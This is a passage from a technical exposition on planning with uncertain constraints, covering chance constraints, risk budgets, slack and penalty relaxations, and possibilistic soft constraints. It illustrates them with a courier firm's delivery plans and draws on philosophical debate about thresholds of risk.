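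Knowing the guest list before cooking would raise the host's chance of success slightly, to 55%, because a suitable dinner exists unless Gargantua and Pantagruel both come, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Similarly, on a day when the courier firm can't hire a van, its safest choice is plan B, which has a 70% chance of being acceptable. A dispatcher who knew in advance which requirements were binding would have an 83% chance of finding an acceptable plan, because one of plans B to E is acceptable unless all three requirements are binding.

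Fargier and colleagues also describe a search that avoids examining every plan. It fixes one decision at a time and calculates the highest chance of success that any completion of the partial plan could have. If a partial plan leaves a van out overnight, that chance is at most 40%, because R has a 60% probability of being binding. Once the search has found a plan with a 70% chance of success, it can drop this partial plan and all its completions.

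Maximising the probability of success leaves cost out of the decision. If the courier firm can hire a van, this rule selects plan A whether it costs 1,600 or 16,000. A chance constraint instead sets a minimum probability of success, and the solver finds the lowest-cost plan that meets it.

### Choosing among complete specifications

Instead of a probability for each constraint, a system may have several complete specifications, exactly one of them correct. Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, study this case for robots. Their specifications are formulas in linear temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events, such as "place the large plate before the small one". They compare four criteria:

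| Criterion | What the robot tries to satisfy |
|---|---|
| Most likely | The single most probable specification |
| Maximum coverage | As many specifications as possible, whatever their probabilities |
| Minimum regret | Specifications with the highest total probability |
| Chance constrained | The most probable specifications, taken in order until their total probability reaches 1 − δ |

Here δ serves the same purpose as ε. "Minimum regret" means the highest chance of satisfying the real specification, the same criterion as in the dinner example, and does not refer to regret as defined earlier.

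In a small test, the robot had to visit the right one of three places, which had probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35 of being that place. Under the most-likely criterion, it was sure to visit only the first. With δ = 0.3, it had to visit the first and third, whose probabilities add up to 0.75, and could skip the second. Under the other two criteria, it visited all three.

The criteria also differ when specifications conflict. In another test, two compatible specifications had probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15, and both conflicted with a third that had a probability of 0.80. Maximum coverage satisfied the first two and not the third. This would be a poor rule for formulations sampled from a language model, because it would favour several variants of one unlikely reading over the likely one.

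Shah and colleagues then had a robot lay a table with eight objects, three of which had to go down in a fixed order. An earlier system had inferred 25 possible specifications from 30 human demonstrations, and the correct one was only the fourth most probable. They ran each criterion 20,000 times in simulation:

| Criterion | Specifications used | Runs that broke a real rule | Different orders of placing the objects |
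|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most probable specification lacked one of the real ordering rules, and the robot that followed it broke a rule in half of its runs. Adding two more specifications almost eliminated the violations, even though none of the three was correct. Safer criteria also left the robot fewer ways to lay the table, much as safer delivery plans cost the courier firm more.

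All 20,000 runs had the same correct specification, so the experiment tested one uncertain case 20,000 times. Its 13 violations therefore do not show that a 30% limit is far safer than it sounds. Testing the limit would require many different tasks, to measure how often the omitted specifications turn out to matter.

For the courier firm, this version of the chance constraint can also be stricter than necessary. The most probable of the eight possible specifications are H with R (39.9%), H alone (26.6%) and all three together (17.1%). With δ = 0.32, the first two add up to 66.5%, just short of the 68% needed, so the third must be included and only plan A qualifies. Yet plan B has a 70% chance of being acceptable, because it also satisfies less probable specifications, such as R alone. Applying the limit directly to the plan would allow plan B and so make better use of the firm's risk allowance.

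### A budget for risk

Let pᵢ be the probability that candidate constraint i is binding, and V the set of candidates that a plan breaks. The plan is acceptable if none of the candidates in V is binding. If they are independent,

P(plan is acceptable) = ∏ (1 − pᵢ), taken over all i in V

The chance constraint requires this product to be at least 1 − ε. Solvers handle sums better than products, so we take logarithms and reverse the signs:

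∑ −ln(1 − pᵢ) ≤ −ln(1 − ε), with the sum taken over all i in V

Each candidate now has a fixed weight, and the total weight of the candidates that the plan breaks cannot exceed the right-hand side. The weights are 3.00 for H, 0.36 for N and 0.92 for R.

To put this into a solver, we give each candidate a variable y that is 1 if the plan may break it and 0 if not. For the noon deadline, with times in hours and deliveries ending at 6 p.m., the line is

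arrival time ≤ 12 + 6·y(N), for every pharmacy

If y(N) is 0, the deadline is noon. If it is 1, the deadline is 6 p.m., which rules nothing out. After similar lines for H and R, the remaining problem is

minimise cost
subject to 3.00·y(H) + 0.36·y(N) + 0.92·y(R) ≤ −ln(1 − ε)

Commercial solvers routinely handle such *mixed-integer* problems, in which some variables can take only whole values.

| Plan | Breaks | Budget used | Chance of breaking a binding requirement | Cost |
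|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0 | 0% | 1,600 |
| B | N | 0.36 | 30% | 1,000 |
| C | R | 0.92 | 60% | 900 |
| D | H | 3.00 | 95% | 950 |
| E | N and R | 1.27 | 72% | 800 |

With ε = 0.10 the budget is 0.11, and only plan A fits. With ε = 0.35 it is 0.43, and the solver chooses plan B. With ε = 0.65 it is 1.05, which is enough for plan C but not for plan E. The solver never chooses plan D, because plan C is cheaper and safer.

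The solver has to enforce any candidate whose probability exceeds ε, because leaving it out would exceed the risk budget on its own. With a limit of 5%, the solver enforces every requirement that has more than a 5% chance of being real, which is close to enforcing everything. A chance constraint saves money only if the firm accepts a substantial risk or the request contains candidates to which the model assigns a very low probability. A requirement with a probability of 1 has an infinite weight, so it is a hard constraint.

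### Individual and joint limits

A limit can apply to each requirement separately or to all of them together. Suppose the firm sets a separate limit of 0.65 for each. The solver may then break N and R, whose probabilities are 0.30 and 0.60, but not H. It chooses plan E, at 800, which breaks both N and R. The probability that at least one of the two is binding is 1 − 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.72, so a joint limit of 0.65 would have excluded plan E.

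A plan can satisfy a limit on the probability of breaking each requirement and still have a much higher probability of breaking at least one. This gap widens as requests get longer and produce more candidate constraints. If a plan breaks ten candidates, each with an independent 5% chance of being binding, it satisfies a separate 5% limit on each, but its chance of breaking at least one real requirement is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Miller and Wagner developed joint chance constraints in 1965 for the same problem with uncertain data.

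The choice between the two depends on who bears the consequences. If one dispatcher will reject the whole plan because of any breach, the joint probability matters. If the pharmacies care only about the deadline and the fleet manager only about the vans, separate limits let each of them know what to expect. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) uses separate limits in its framework for machine-learning algorithms. The user defines each kind of undesirable behaviour and sets the highest acceptable probability for it. With many such definitions, the chance that at least one of these behaviours occurs can still be high.

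### When the readings are correlated

A language model's readings of N and R may be correlated, in which case the product formula no longer holds. Correlation doesn't affect plans that break only one candidate, but it can change the risk of plan E considerably:

| Relationship between N and R | Risk of plan E | Choice under a joint limit of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| N is binding only if R is too | 60% | E, at 800 |
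| Independent | 72% | C, at 900 |
| Never both binding | 90% | C, at 900 |

If nothing is known about the correlation, the *union bound* provides a safe estimate. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. We can therefore replace the logarithmic weights with the probabilities themselves:

∑ pᵢ·yᵢ ≤ ε

For plan E, the sum is 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.90, which is the worst case in the table. The bound is conservative when the probabilities are large and nearly exact when they are small. For ten independent risks of 5% each, it gives 50% when the true probability is about 40%, but for ten of 0.5% each, it gives 5% when the true probability is about 4.9%.

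Dividing the limit equally among the requirements in advance is also safe, but it can be much more expensive. A joint limit of 0.65 would give each of the three requirements a limit of about 0.22. All three have probabilities above that, so the firm would have to choose plan A.

Sampled formulations make it possible to do without any formula for the correlation. If the language model has formulated the request K times, the solver gets a variable z(k) for each formulation, which is 1 if the plan may break one of its hard constraints:

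y(i) ≤ z(k), for every constraint i that is hard in formulation k
z(1) + … + z(K) ≤ ε·K

Suppose 12 of 20 formulations contain a hard R, 6 of those 12 also contain a hard N, and the other 8 contain neither. Plan E fails in 12 of the 20. A limit of 0.65 allows 13 failures, so the solver chooses plan E. This method can also handle uncertainty about numbers and scope. If one formulation has a noon deadline for pharmacies and another has it for every customer, the solver can check the plan against each version as written.

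Twenty formulations are too few for a reliable check. If N and R are independent in the model's readings, plan E should fail in 72% of them, but in a sample of 20 it has a 32% probability of failing in 13 or fewer and so passing. With 200 samples, that probability falls to about 2%. Small limits need even more samples, because a requirement that the model treats as hard only 3% of the time will probably be missing from all 20 formulations.

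### Equal probabilities, unequal harm

Like the more-likely-than-not rule, a chance constraint does not depend on how much damage a breach does. If H had the same 0.30 probability as N, a limit of 0.35 would lead to plan D, which is 50 cheaper than plan B but does five times as much damage on average.

The size of an individual breach doesn't matter either. Once a plan reaches one pharmacy at 12:01, the full weight for breaking N applies, and the solver can leave every other pharmacy until 6 p.m. without adding to the penalty. Marklund and colleagues make a related point about harm in general. A single threshold between better and worse would put a robot that knocks over a vase in the same class as one that causes a catastrophe, because both make things worse. They conclude that a definition of catastrophe needs degrees.

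The firm can partly correct this by setting stricter limits for more serious requirements. It might allow a 1% risk for legal rules and a joint risk of 35% for everything else, which would rule out plan D even if H had a probability of only 0.30. It could also split the noon deadline into "by noon" and "by 2 p.m.", each with its own probability. But someone then has to sort the requirements by how much harm breaking them would do, and a firm that can do this with any precision may as well put a price on each violation.

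### What a stated 5% is worth

The baker's 5% is the share of days on which the bread runs out, which the baker can count over a year. The courier firm's deadline, however, is either binding or not, and this doesn't change from day to day. If it is binding, plan B breaks it every day until somebody complains. The 30% is how often a requirement is binding among similar messages from many firms. A company that runs the planning system can rely on that average, but it is little help to a customer who really needs deliveries by noon.

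Thomas and colleagues apply their guarantee to the algorithm for a similar reason. They point out that ordinary chance constraints require the probability distribution of the data, which users often don't know. Their framework requires the algorithm's designer to use statistical tests to ensure that it returns an acceptable solution with at least a stated probability over the data it might receive. One of their algorithms, which predicts students' grades, used records from 43,303 students and kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with a probability of about 95%. A courier planner could offer a comparable guarantee only if its developer had a large collection of past requests in which users had said which requirements were binding.

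Without such data, the actual risk can exceed the limit unnoticed. Suppose that a plan breaks two candidates, each with a stated probability of 5%. The calculated joint risk is 9.75%, which is within a limit of 10%. If the real figure for such candidates is 15%, the risk is 1 − 0.85², or about 28%, but the solver would still report that the plan meets the chance constraint.

Optimisation can make errors in the stated probabilities worse. The solver breaks the candidate constraints that save the most money relative to their stated probability, so an underestimated probability is more likely to affect the plan than an overestimated one. Even if 5% of all candidates rated at 5% are binding, the share may be higher among those the solver breaks. For instance, a user may have a strong reason to mention a rule because following it is expensive. A developer should therefore also check calibration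 among the constraints that finished plans have broken.

### Choosing the limit

The courier's message doesn't include a value for ε, and choosing one seems arbitrary. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, raises this problem for moral rules, asking why an act should be entirely permissible if the probability of breaking a promise is 0.27 but strictly forbidden if it is 0.28.

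For the courier firm, the exact limit often makes no difference, because every limit from 0.30 to just under 0.60 leads to plan B. The firm can also run the solver with several limits and show the dispatcher the results. Accepting a 30% risk saves 600, while raising it to 60% saves only another 100. Most people would find it easier to choose from these results than to name an acceptable probability in advance.

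Choosing ε still expresses a judgement about harm. A dispatcher who accepts a 30% risk of missing a binding deadline to save 600 treats a breach as costing less than 2,000, the break-even figure for plans A and B. A developer who sets ε = 0.05 as the software's default makes that judgement for every customer, most of whom will never know. In the framework of Thomas and colleagues, the user makes this choice.

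### Absolute prohibitions and thresholds of risk

Calling a constraint hard also seems to contradict accepting a 5% risk of breaking it. Philosophers have debated this problem for absolute moral prohibitions, which apply however much good a violation would do. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, describe a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. A rescuer can save them only by shooting the skier, but doesn't know for certain whether the skier is acting on purpose. If killing an innocent person is absolutely wrong, how sure does the rescuer have to be that the skier isn't innocent?

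Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three possible answers:

- **No risk is acceptable.** Almost every act has some tiny chance of breaking an absolute rule, so almost everything is forbidden. The counterpart in optimisation is to enforce every candidate constraint, however improbable.
- **Any risk short of certainty is acceptable if enough good comes of it.** As hardly anything is ever certain, the prohibition almost never applies.
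- **Risks below some threshold are acceptable.** This is the counterpart of a chance constraint.

Smith and Jackson argue that the third answer leads to a paradox, and Huemer develops the argument. If the threshold is 5% and two acts each carry an independent 4% risk of breaking the prohibition, each act is permissible whether or not the other is performed. Performing both is forbidden, however, because the chance of breaking the prohibition at least once is then 7.8%. In the same way, separate limits on N and R allow plan E, although a joint limit forbids it.

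Applying the limit to a whole series of acts works well for a single delivery plan, because the solver chooses all its parts at once, but it works badly for a long series of decisions. Huemer considers a court system that convicts only if the probability of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold. Over millions of trials, it will still almost certainly punish someone innocent, so a limit on the total risk would rule out criminal justice in any large society. Similarly, a planning service with 250 unrelated requests a year could keep its risk for the whole year at 5% only by limiting the risk of each plan to about 0.02%, which in practice means enforcing every constraint.

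*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, 2008) defends thresholds by considering what each individual is entitled to object to. If the prohibition exists to protect individuals, the threshold can apply to the risk that each person faces. Two acts that are each permissible and endanger different people are then also permissible together, since nobody's own risk exceeds the threshold. This supports individual limits, and it suits a courier firm whose pharmacies each care only about their own parcels.

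Huemer raises a problem for rules of this kind. Suppose the threshold is 10% and a soldier can end a war either by shooting a person who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by letting a computer destroy one of ten cities at random, killing a million civilians. The rule forbids the shooting but permits destroying a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of only 10%. Individual chance constraints have the same loophole. If a courier firm picks one of ten pharmacies at random each day and delivers to it late, no pharmacy's daily risk exceeds 10%, but the firm misses a deadline every day. A planner that uses individual limits therefore also needs a limit on the total number of breaches.

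Tarsney takes up the complaint that any threshold is arbitrary and derives one. In his example, someone may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather go to a game. Keeping a real promise counts as infinitely good and breaking one as infinitely bad. If there was no promise, painting is worth 5 and the game 20. Let p be the probability that there was a promise. For any level of value, we can compare how likely each option is to reach it:

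| | At least 5 | At least 20 | Infinitely good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 1 | p | p |
| Game | 1 − p | 1 − p | 0 |

If p is at least 0.5, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. Painting is then the better choice for anyone who prefers more value to less, so the threshold of 0.5 follows from the argument. Applying this threshold to each of the courier's requirements separately would enforce H and R but not N, which would lead to plan B.

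The derivation depends on treating a kept promise as infinitely good. If keeping it were worth only 5, painting could not reach 20, and no probability short of certainty would make it the better choice by this test. The courier's situation is closer to this finite case, because the firm gains nothing extraordinary from an on-time pharmacy delivery. Tarsney also answers the paradox of combined acts, though he considers his answer "intuitively imperfect", if better than earlier replies.

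Huemer himself concludes that no consideration should have infinite weight. If an act that is certain to break a rule has weight W against it, an act with probability p of breaking the rule has weight p × W against it. The weights of several acts then add up, and no threshold is necessary. However, someone has to supply W, and very large values are a problem too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, moral theories of all kinds can make decisions depend implausibly on tiny probabilities of enormous stakes. An infinite penalty similarly gives a far-fetched reading of the courier's message the force of a legal rule.

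## Replacing uncertain requirements with penalties: soft-constraint relaxations

Huemer's finite weights correspond directly to penalties in optimisation. The courier firm can penalise each plan for the candidate constraints it breaks, rather than forbid plans that might break a binding requirement, and let the solver trade the penalty off against the other costs. This is a *relaxation* of the constraints. It nearly always leaves the solver with a plan, and unlike a chance constraint, it accounts for how much damage a breach does. But someone has to estimate that damage, and a penalty function of the wrong shape can produce a plan that is wrong whatever the user meant.

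### Slack variables

Relaxing a constraint takes three steps. For the noon deadline (N) they are:

1. Give each pharmacy a slack variable s, which cannot be negative, and change the constraint to "arrival time ≤ 12:00 + s". If the parcel arrives at 12:20, s has to be at least 20 minutes.
2. Add a charge to the objective, for example w·s, where w is the price of a minute's delay.
3. Solve the new problem. Since slack costs money, the solver makes s no larger than necessary, and in the finished plan it equals the delay.

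The dispatcher can see from the final values of s which pharmacies will get their parcels late and by how much. The eight-hour day (H) works the same way, with slack measured in overtime. For the return to the depot (R), the slack variable can only be 0 or 1, because a van is either back or not.

An equation needs two slack variables, one for each direction. In the example of the seven distribution centres, each centre's equation would become

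stock + received − sent = need + surplus − shortage

The firm can then charge for a shortage and nothing for a surplus.

Engineers who design automatic controllers use relaxation because a controller must always produce an answer. In *model predictive control*, a chemical plant's controller, for example, solves a new optimisation problem every few moments to choose the next valve settings. If a disturbance pushes the plant outside a hard limit, the problem may have no solution, which leaves the controller with no setting to send. *On the Effect of Constraint Softening on the Stability and Performance* recommends softening limits on performance where possible, since hard ones can also make the plant unstable.

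### Linear, quadratic and fixed charges

A penalty can depend on the violations in different ways. The Gurobi solver's built-in relaxation tool can add up the violations, add up their squares, or count the violated constraints. Gurobi's *Infeasibility Analysis* describes these three options as the L1, L2 and L0 norms of the violations.

The haulier from the earlier example shows the difference. Every tonne of gravel earns 10, the weight limit is 8 tonnes, and the lorry can physically hold 12. If the haulier loads s tonnes too many, the extra profit is 10s, and the solver compares this with the charge:

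| Charge for s excess tonnes | Excess load the solver chooses |
|---|---|
| Linear, 9s | 4 tonnes |
| Linear, 11s | none |
| Quadratic, 5s² | 1 tonne |
| Quadratic, 50s² | 0.1 tonnes |
| Fixed, 30 for any excess | 4 tonnes |
| Fixed, 50 for any excess | none |

With a linear charge, the solver fills the lorry if the charge per excess tonne is below the profit of 10 per tonne, and keeps the load at the limit if it is above. With a quadratic charge, the first few kilograms over the limit add almost nothing to the charge but earn their full profit, so some overload is always profitable. For a charge of q·s², the best overload is 5/q tonnes, as long as the lorry can hold it. Raising q shrinks the overload but never removes it. A fixed charge does not depend on the size of the overload, so the solver exceeds the limit only if the charge is less than the largest possible gain, which is 40.

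The shape of the penalty also determines how a plan distributes violations. Suppose the courier firm can reach either one pharmacy 30 minutes late or ten pharmacies 3 minutes late each. A linear penalty treats these as equally bad. A quadratic penalty is ten times as large for the single long delay (900 against 90 squared minutes), so it favours spreading delays across customers. A fixed penalty per late pharmacy is ten times as large for the ten short delays, so it favours concentrating delays on a few customers. The right shape depends on whether pharmacies mind long delays or any delay.

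Fixed charges take more computation because they need variables that are 0 or 1. *FeasRelax (Feasibility Relaxation)*, from the documentation of AIMMS, another optimisation package, notes that counting violations turns a linear program into a mixed-integer one.

### When a penalty keeps a constraint completely

The haulier's decision changes at a linear charge of 10 per tonne. This figure is the constraint's *multiplier*, which is how much the maximum profit would rise if the limit rose by one tonne. A linear charge above the multiplier has the same effect as a hard constraint, and mathematicians call such a penalty *exact*. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) calls the smallest charge that works at a given optimum the least exact penalty parameter.

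*A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) states that a convex constrained problem and its penalised version have the same solutions if every constraint has the same penalty weight and that weight is larger than every Lagrange multiplier. In a convex problem, any mixture of two feasible plans is also feasible, and its objective value is no higher than the same mixture of their objective values. The result also requires Slater's condition, which is that some plan satisfies the constraints with room to spare.

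The charges don't all have to exceed the largest multiplier. According to *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models, it is enough if the weight wᵢ of each constraint gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 exceeds that constraint's own multiplier λᵢ. If x* is the best feasible plan, the proof compares three quantities:

f(x) + ∑ wᵢ·max(0, gᵢ(x)) ≥ f(x) + ∑ λᵢ·gᵢ(x) ≥ f(x*)

The first inequality holds because each weight is larger than its multiplier, and it is strict if x violates anything. The second is an assumption about the problem. It requires that no plan beats x* once it pays λᵢ for each unit of violation and gets λᵢ back for each unit of unused room. The haulier's problem meets this assumption. The cost is f(x) = −10x, the constraint is x − 8 ≤ 0, and the multiplier is 10, so the middle expression is

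−10x + 10(x − 8) = −80

for every load. At 11 per excess tonne, any overload therefore leaves the haulier with less than the profit of 80 from a legal load.

A quadratic penalty achieves this only in the limit, as its weight goes to infinity. With an exact penalty, the program has to raise the weight in stages, because the multipliers are usually unknown before the problem has been solved (*Path Following in the Exact Penalty Method of Convex Programming*, 2012). Starting with a very large weight is not a safe alternative. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* warns that a linear term that is too small can lose exactness, but gives an example in which a large one does harm.

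With only five plans to choose from, the courier firm can find its thresholds by comparing costs. If H and R are hard, the solver keeps the noon deadline once the charge for breaking it exceeds 600, the difference in cost between plans A and B. If the solver may also break R for a charge of 300, plan C becomes available at a total of 1,200, and a charge of just over 200 is enough to keep N. The charge needed to protect one requirement therefore depends on whether the solver may break the others, and at what charge.

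All of this explains how to make a penalty act like a hard constraint, which is the wrong aim when the constraint may not be real. A developer who raises every penalty until the violations disappear is enforcing every constraint again, with a more complicated program. If a penalty is meant to reflect doubt about a constraint, its size has to be based on the harm a violation might do, not on the multiplier.

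### Probability times loss

Let p be the probability that a constraint is binding and L(x) the loss that plan x causes if it breaks the constraint and the constraint is binding. If breaking a constraint that isn't binding does no harm, the expected loss is

p·L(x) + (1 − p)·0 = p·L(x)

The right charge is the probability that the limit is real multiplied by the loss from breaking it. If the haulier's 8-tonne limit has a 0.5 chance of being real and an overload would cost 15 per excess tonne, the charge is 7.5. This is less than the 10 that each tonne earns, so the solver fills the lorry. The expected profit is 120 − 4 × 7.5 = 90, compared with 80 for a legal load. If the loss is 30 per excess tonne, the charge is 15. A full lorry would earn only 60 on average, so the solver keeps to the limit.

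Combining this with the exact-penalty result gives a rule for when the solver respects a doubtful limit. If λ is the multiplier and L the loss per unit, it does so when

p·L > λ, or p > λ / L

For the haulier, obeying the limit is worthwhile only if the limit's probability is above 2/3 when the loss is 15 per tonne, or above 1/3 when the loss is 30. Like chance constraints, this method has a probability threshold, but nobody has to choose it because the gain and loss from breaking the limit determine it. The threshold falls as breaches become more harmful and rises as they become more profitable.

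For the courier firm, the charges are 0.95 × 5,000 = 4,750 for H, 0.30 × 1,000 = 300 for N and 0.60 × 500 = 300 for R:

| Plan | Breaks | Cost of the plan | Charges | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 |
| B | N | 1,000 | 300 | 1,300 |
| C | R | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
| D | H | 950 | 4,750 | 5,700 |
| E | N and R | 800 | 600 | 1,400 |

Plan C has the lowest total, although neither the more-likely-than-not rule nor a chance constraint with a limit below 0.60 would have allowed it. It is twice as likely as plan B to break a binding requirement, but the penalty would be half as large, so the two plans have equal expected penalties. Plan C's total is lower because it costs less to carry out.

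Correlation between the readings doesn't affect these totals, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Plan E has an expected total of 1,400 whether N and R tend to be binding together or never are. Under a joint chance constraint, the same change moved its risk from 60% to 90%. However, this advantage requires that the damages add up. If one breach makes a customer leave, a second does no further damage, and if the firm can cope with one complaint but not two, the second does more damage than the first.

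Penalties can also use the difference between a soft requirement and an absent one, which the example has ignored so far. With several readings r of a sentence, the charge becomes

charge(x) = ∑ P(r)·L(x, r), taken over all readings r

Suppose the noon deadline has a 0.30 probability of being hard, with a loss of 1,000; a 0.50 probability of being soft, with a loss of 100 for annoying the pharmacies; and a 0.20 probability of being absent. The charge is then 300 + 50 + 0 = 350. Plan B rises to 1,350 and plan E to 1,450, while plan C is unaffected and still the best.

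### Priority tiers

The lexicographic order from the SoftOR benchmark avoids weights. The solver minimises the violation in one tier, adds a constraint that holds the violation at that minimum, and moves to the next tier, usually with cost last. The relaxation tool that AIMMS documents can do this in two phases. It first finds the smallest total violation, then optimises the original objective among the plans with that violation. If the optional second phase is skipped, the original objective doesn't affect which plan the tool chooses.

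Tiers represent a ranking well when the user has actually stated it. Goel and colleagues describe both tiers and weighted penalties as common in scheduling and planning. Tiers also prevent a lower price from outweighing a buyer's wishes, as happened in Goel and colleagues' own system.

Tiers are less suitable when it is uncertain whether a requirement exists. If the courier firm ranks H first, then N, then R, and cost last, the solver chooses plan A, which costs 1,600, because it is the only plan that violates no requirement. Even a candidate requirement with a 1% probability of being real would take precedence over any saving. Tiers give a different result from enforcing every requirement only when no van is for hire. In that case, the solver still returns a plan, which is plan C under this ranking, or plan B if R ranks above N.

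Ordering the tiers by probability times loss doesn't solve this, because every tier still ranks above cost. A requirement ranked below cost only breaks ties between plans of equal cost. A doubtful requirement should usually have an influence between these two extremes, which requires a weight.

### An uncertain deadline is not a flexible one

A requirement that is 30% likely to be hard often leads to the same plan as a mild preference, but the two can also require quite different plans. They are easy to confuse because the penalty is multiplied by the probability that the requirement is hard.

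Suppose that each minute of delay after noon saves the courier firm 10, up to a maximum of 60 minutes, because the driver can take a better route. If the deadline is real, which has a probability of 0.30, any delay at all costs 1,000, as the pharmacy cancels its contract. If it isn't real, delay costs nothing. A developer who thinks of the deadline as flexible might add a quadratic charge of 0.5 per squared minute. For a delay of t minutes, the solver then minimises

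−10t + 0.5t²

and chooses t = 10. The true expected loss is 300 for any delay, so the expected net cost looks like this:

| Arrival | Saving | Quadratic charge | True expected loss | Expected net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12:10 | 100 | 50 | 300 | +200 |
| 12:30 | 300 | 450 | 300 | 0 |
| 1:00 | 600 | 1,800 | 300 | −300 |

The solver's compromise is worse than either extreme. Arriving at 12:10 loses the contract if the deadline is real, just as arriving at one o'clock would, and needlessly gives up 500 in savings if it isn't. Any arrival between noon and 12:30 is worse on average than arriving at noon, and arriving just after noon is the worst choice.

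A fixed charge of 0.30 × 1,000 = 300 avoids this. The solver then compares no delay (0) with the full hour's delay (−600 + 300 = −300) and sends the van at one o'clock. If the probability were 0.70, the charge would be 700 and the solver would choose noon. The choice switches at a probability of 0.60, and the solver never chooses 12:10.

The quadratic charge would be right if the pharmacy were flexible and its annoyance grew by 0.5 per squared minute. The best arrival would then be 12:10, with a net saving of 50. But a charge of p·L(x) always has the same shape as L(x), so doubt about whether the deadline exists lowers the charge without turning a step into a curve. A developer should therefore choose the shape by working out the loss from a breach as if the requirement were certainly real, and only then multiply by the probability.

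A gradual penalty can be wrong for a requirement whose status is uncertain but right for a firm requirement whose number is uncertain. Suppose a deadline certainly exists but is equally likely to fall at any moment between noon and one o'clock. A task finished t minutes after noon has a t/60 probability of missing it, so the expected loss rises steadily with t, even though the true deadline is sharp.

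### Possibilistic constraints

The word "soft" has covered both ideas since early research on constraints. *Possibilistic Constraint Satisfaction Problems or "How to handle soft constraints?"* (Schiex, 2013, the online edition of a 1992 paper) defines soft constraints as those "whose satisfaction has not to be certain". It gives each constraint a *necessity degree* between 0 and 1, where 1 makes it an ordinary hard constraint and 0 makes it irrelevant.

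The method judges a plan by the most necessary constraint it breaks. If αᵢ is the degree of constraint i and V the set of constraints that a plan breaks, the plan's rating is

1 − max αᵢ, taken over all i in V

or 1 if it breaks none, and the best plan is the one with the highest rating. Schiex works through the example of a restaurant that plans menus by computer. The house has rules such as red wine with meat, at 0.9. The customer surely wants no oysters (1.0), would like some fish (0.8) and would like to try the sauerkraut (0.2). The best menu has foie gras, the fish of the day, white wine and apple pie. It gets 0.8 because the customer has to do without sauerkraut.

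Schiex uses a delivery deadline to distinguish uncertain requirements from flexible ones. This framework can express "It is 0.7 necessary that the product be delivered before the 21st", which attaches a degree of necessity to a precise deadline. Schiex says it is not meant for "The product should be delivered not too late after the 21st", where the deadline itself is vague. A user could approximate the vague deadline with several precise ones of increasing necessity, but Schiex considers the result far removed from the original statement.

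In another respect, the framework merges how likely a rule is to exist with how much it matters. It uses only maxima and minima, so only the order of the degrees matters, and Schiex accordingly interprets them as degrees of preference. The menu example puts "almost certainly" and "I would like" on the same scale, so a rule that probably doesn't exist and a rule that exists but matters little can both have a degree of 0.2.

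Judging a plan by its worst breach also loses information. If the courier firm used its probabilities as necessity degrees, plans C and E would both get 0.40 because R is the worst breach in each, even though E also breaks N. Pini, Rossi and Venable (2005), in *Uncertainty in soft constraint problems*, mention this as a well-known weakness of taking minima. Multiplying or adding the ratings avoids it, as summing the charges does in the courier example.

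### Keeping preference and robustness apart

Dubois, Fargier and Prade brought the two ideas into one calculation while giving each its own symbol. The subtitle of their *Possibility theory in constraint satisfaction problems* (1996) names priority, preference and uncertainty separately. As Pini and colleagues describe the method, each value a of a variable outside the planner's control, such as the weather, has a possibility π(a). This is 1 if nothing speaks against the value and 0 if the value is impossible. Let μ(d, a) be how well plan d satisfies a constraint if the value turns out to be a. The plan's rating for this constraint is

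min over all a of max( μ(d, a), 1 − π(a) )

A plan rates highly if it works well for every value except implausible ones. Its overall score is the minimum of this rating and its ratings for ordinary preferences, and the method chooses the plan with the highest score.

That last step hides the reason for a low rating. Pini and colleagues compare two solutions, one with a preference of 0.3 and a robustness of 0.9, the other with a preference of 0.9 and a robustness of 0.3. Robustness measures how safe a solution is against the uncontrolled values. Both solutions get 0.3 overall, but a dispatcher at the courier firm would want to tell them apart. The first could be a plan that breaks no possible rule but makes drivers start at five in the morning, which they dislike, and the second could be one that suits everyone but risks a pharmacy contract.

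Pini and colleagues therefore report preference and robustness as a pair and offer three ways to order the pairs. The "risky" order ranks plans by preference and uses robustness to break ties, the "safe" order does the opposite, and the "diplomatic" order ranks one plan above another only if neither figure is worse and at least one is better. The first two are two-tier lexicographic orders. A longer version of this work, *Soft constraint problems with uncontrollable variables* (Pini, Rossi and Venable, 2010), describes a program that solves such problems. One of its examples is a satellite that photographs the earth. The operator has preferences about energy use and picture quality, but clouds may hide the target.

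This research was also used in industry. Sabbadin, Dubois and colleagues report a wine industry case in which constraints could be flexible, have different priorities or contain imprecisely known numbers. A planner for the courier firm would also need to handle constraints that may not exist. Its developer could do this by making each requirement's status an uncontrolled variable, as in the dinner example by Fargier and colleagues.

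The extension to costs shows why multiplying is better than taking minima and maxima. Pini and colleagues adapt their formula to penalties by rating a plan's uncertain constraint at

max over all a of min( loss(d, a), π(a) )

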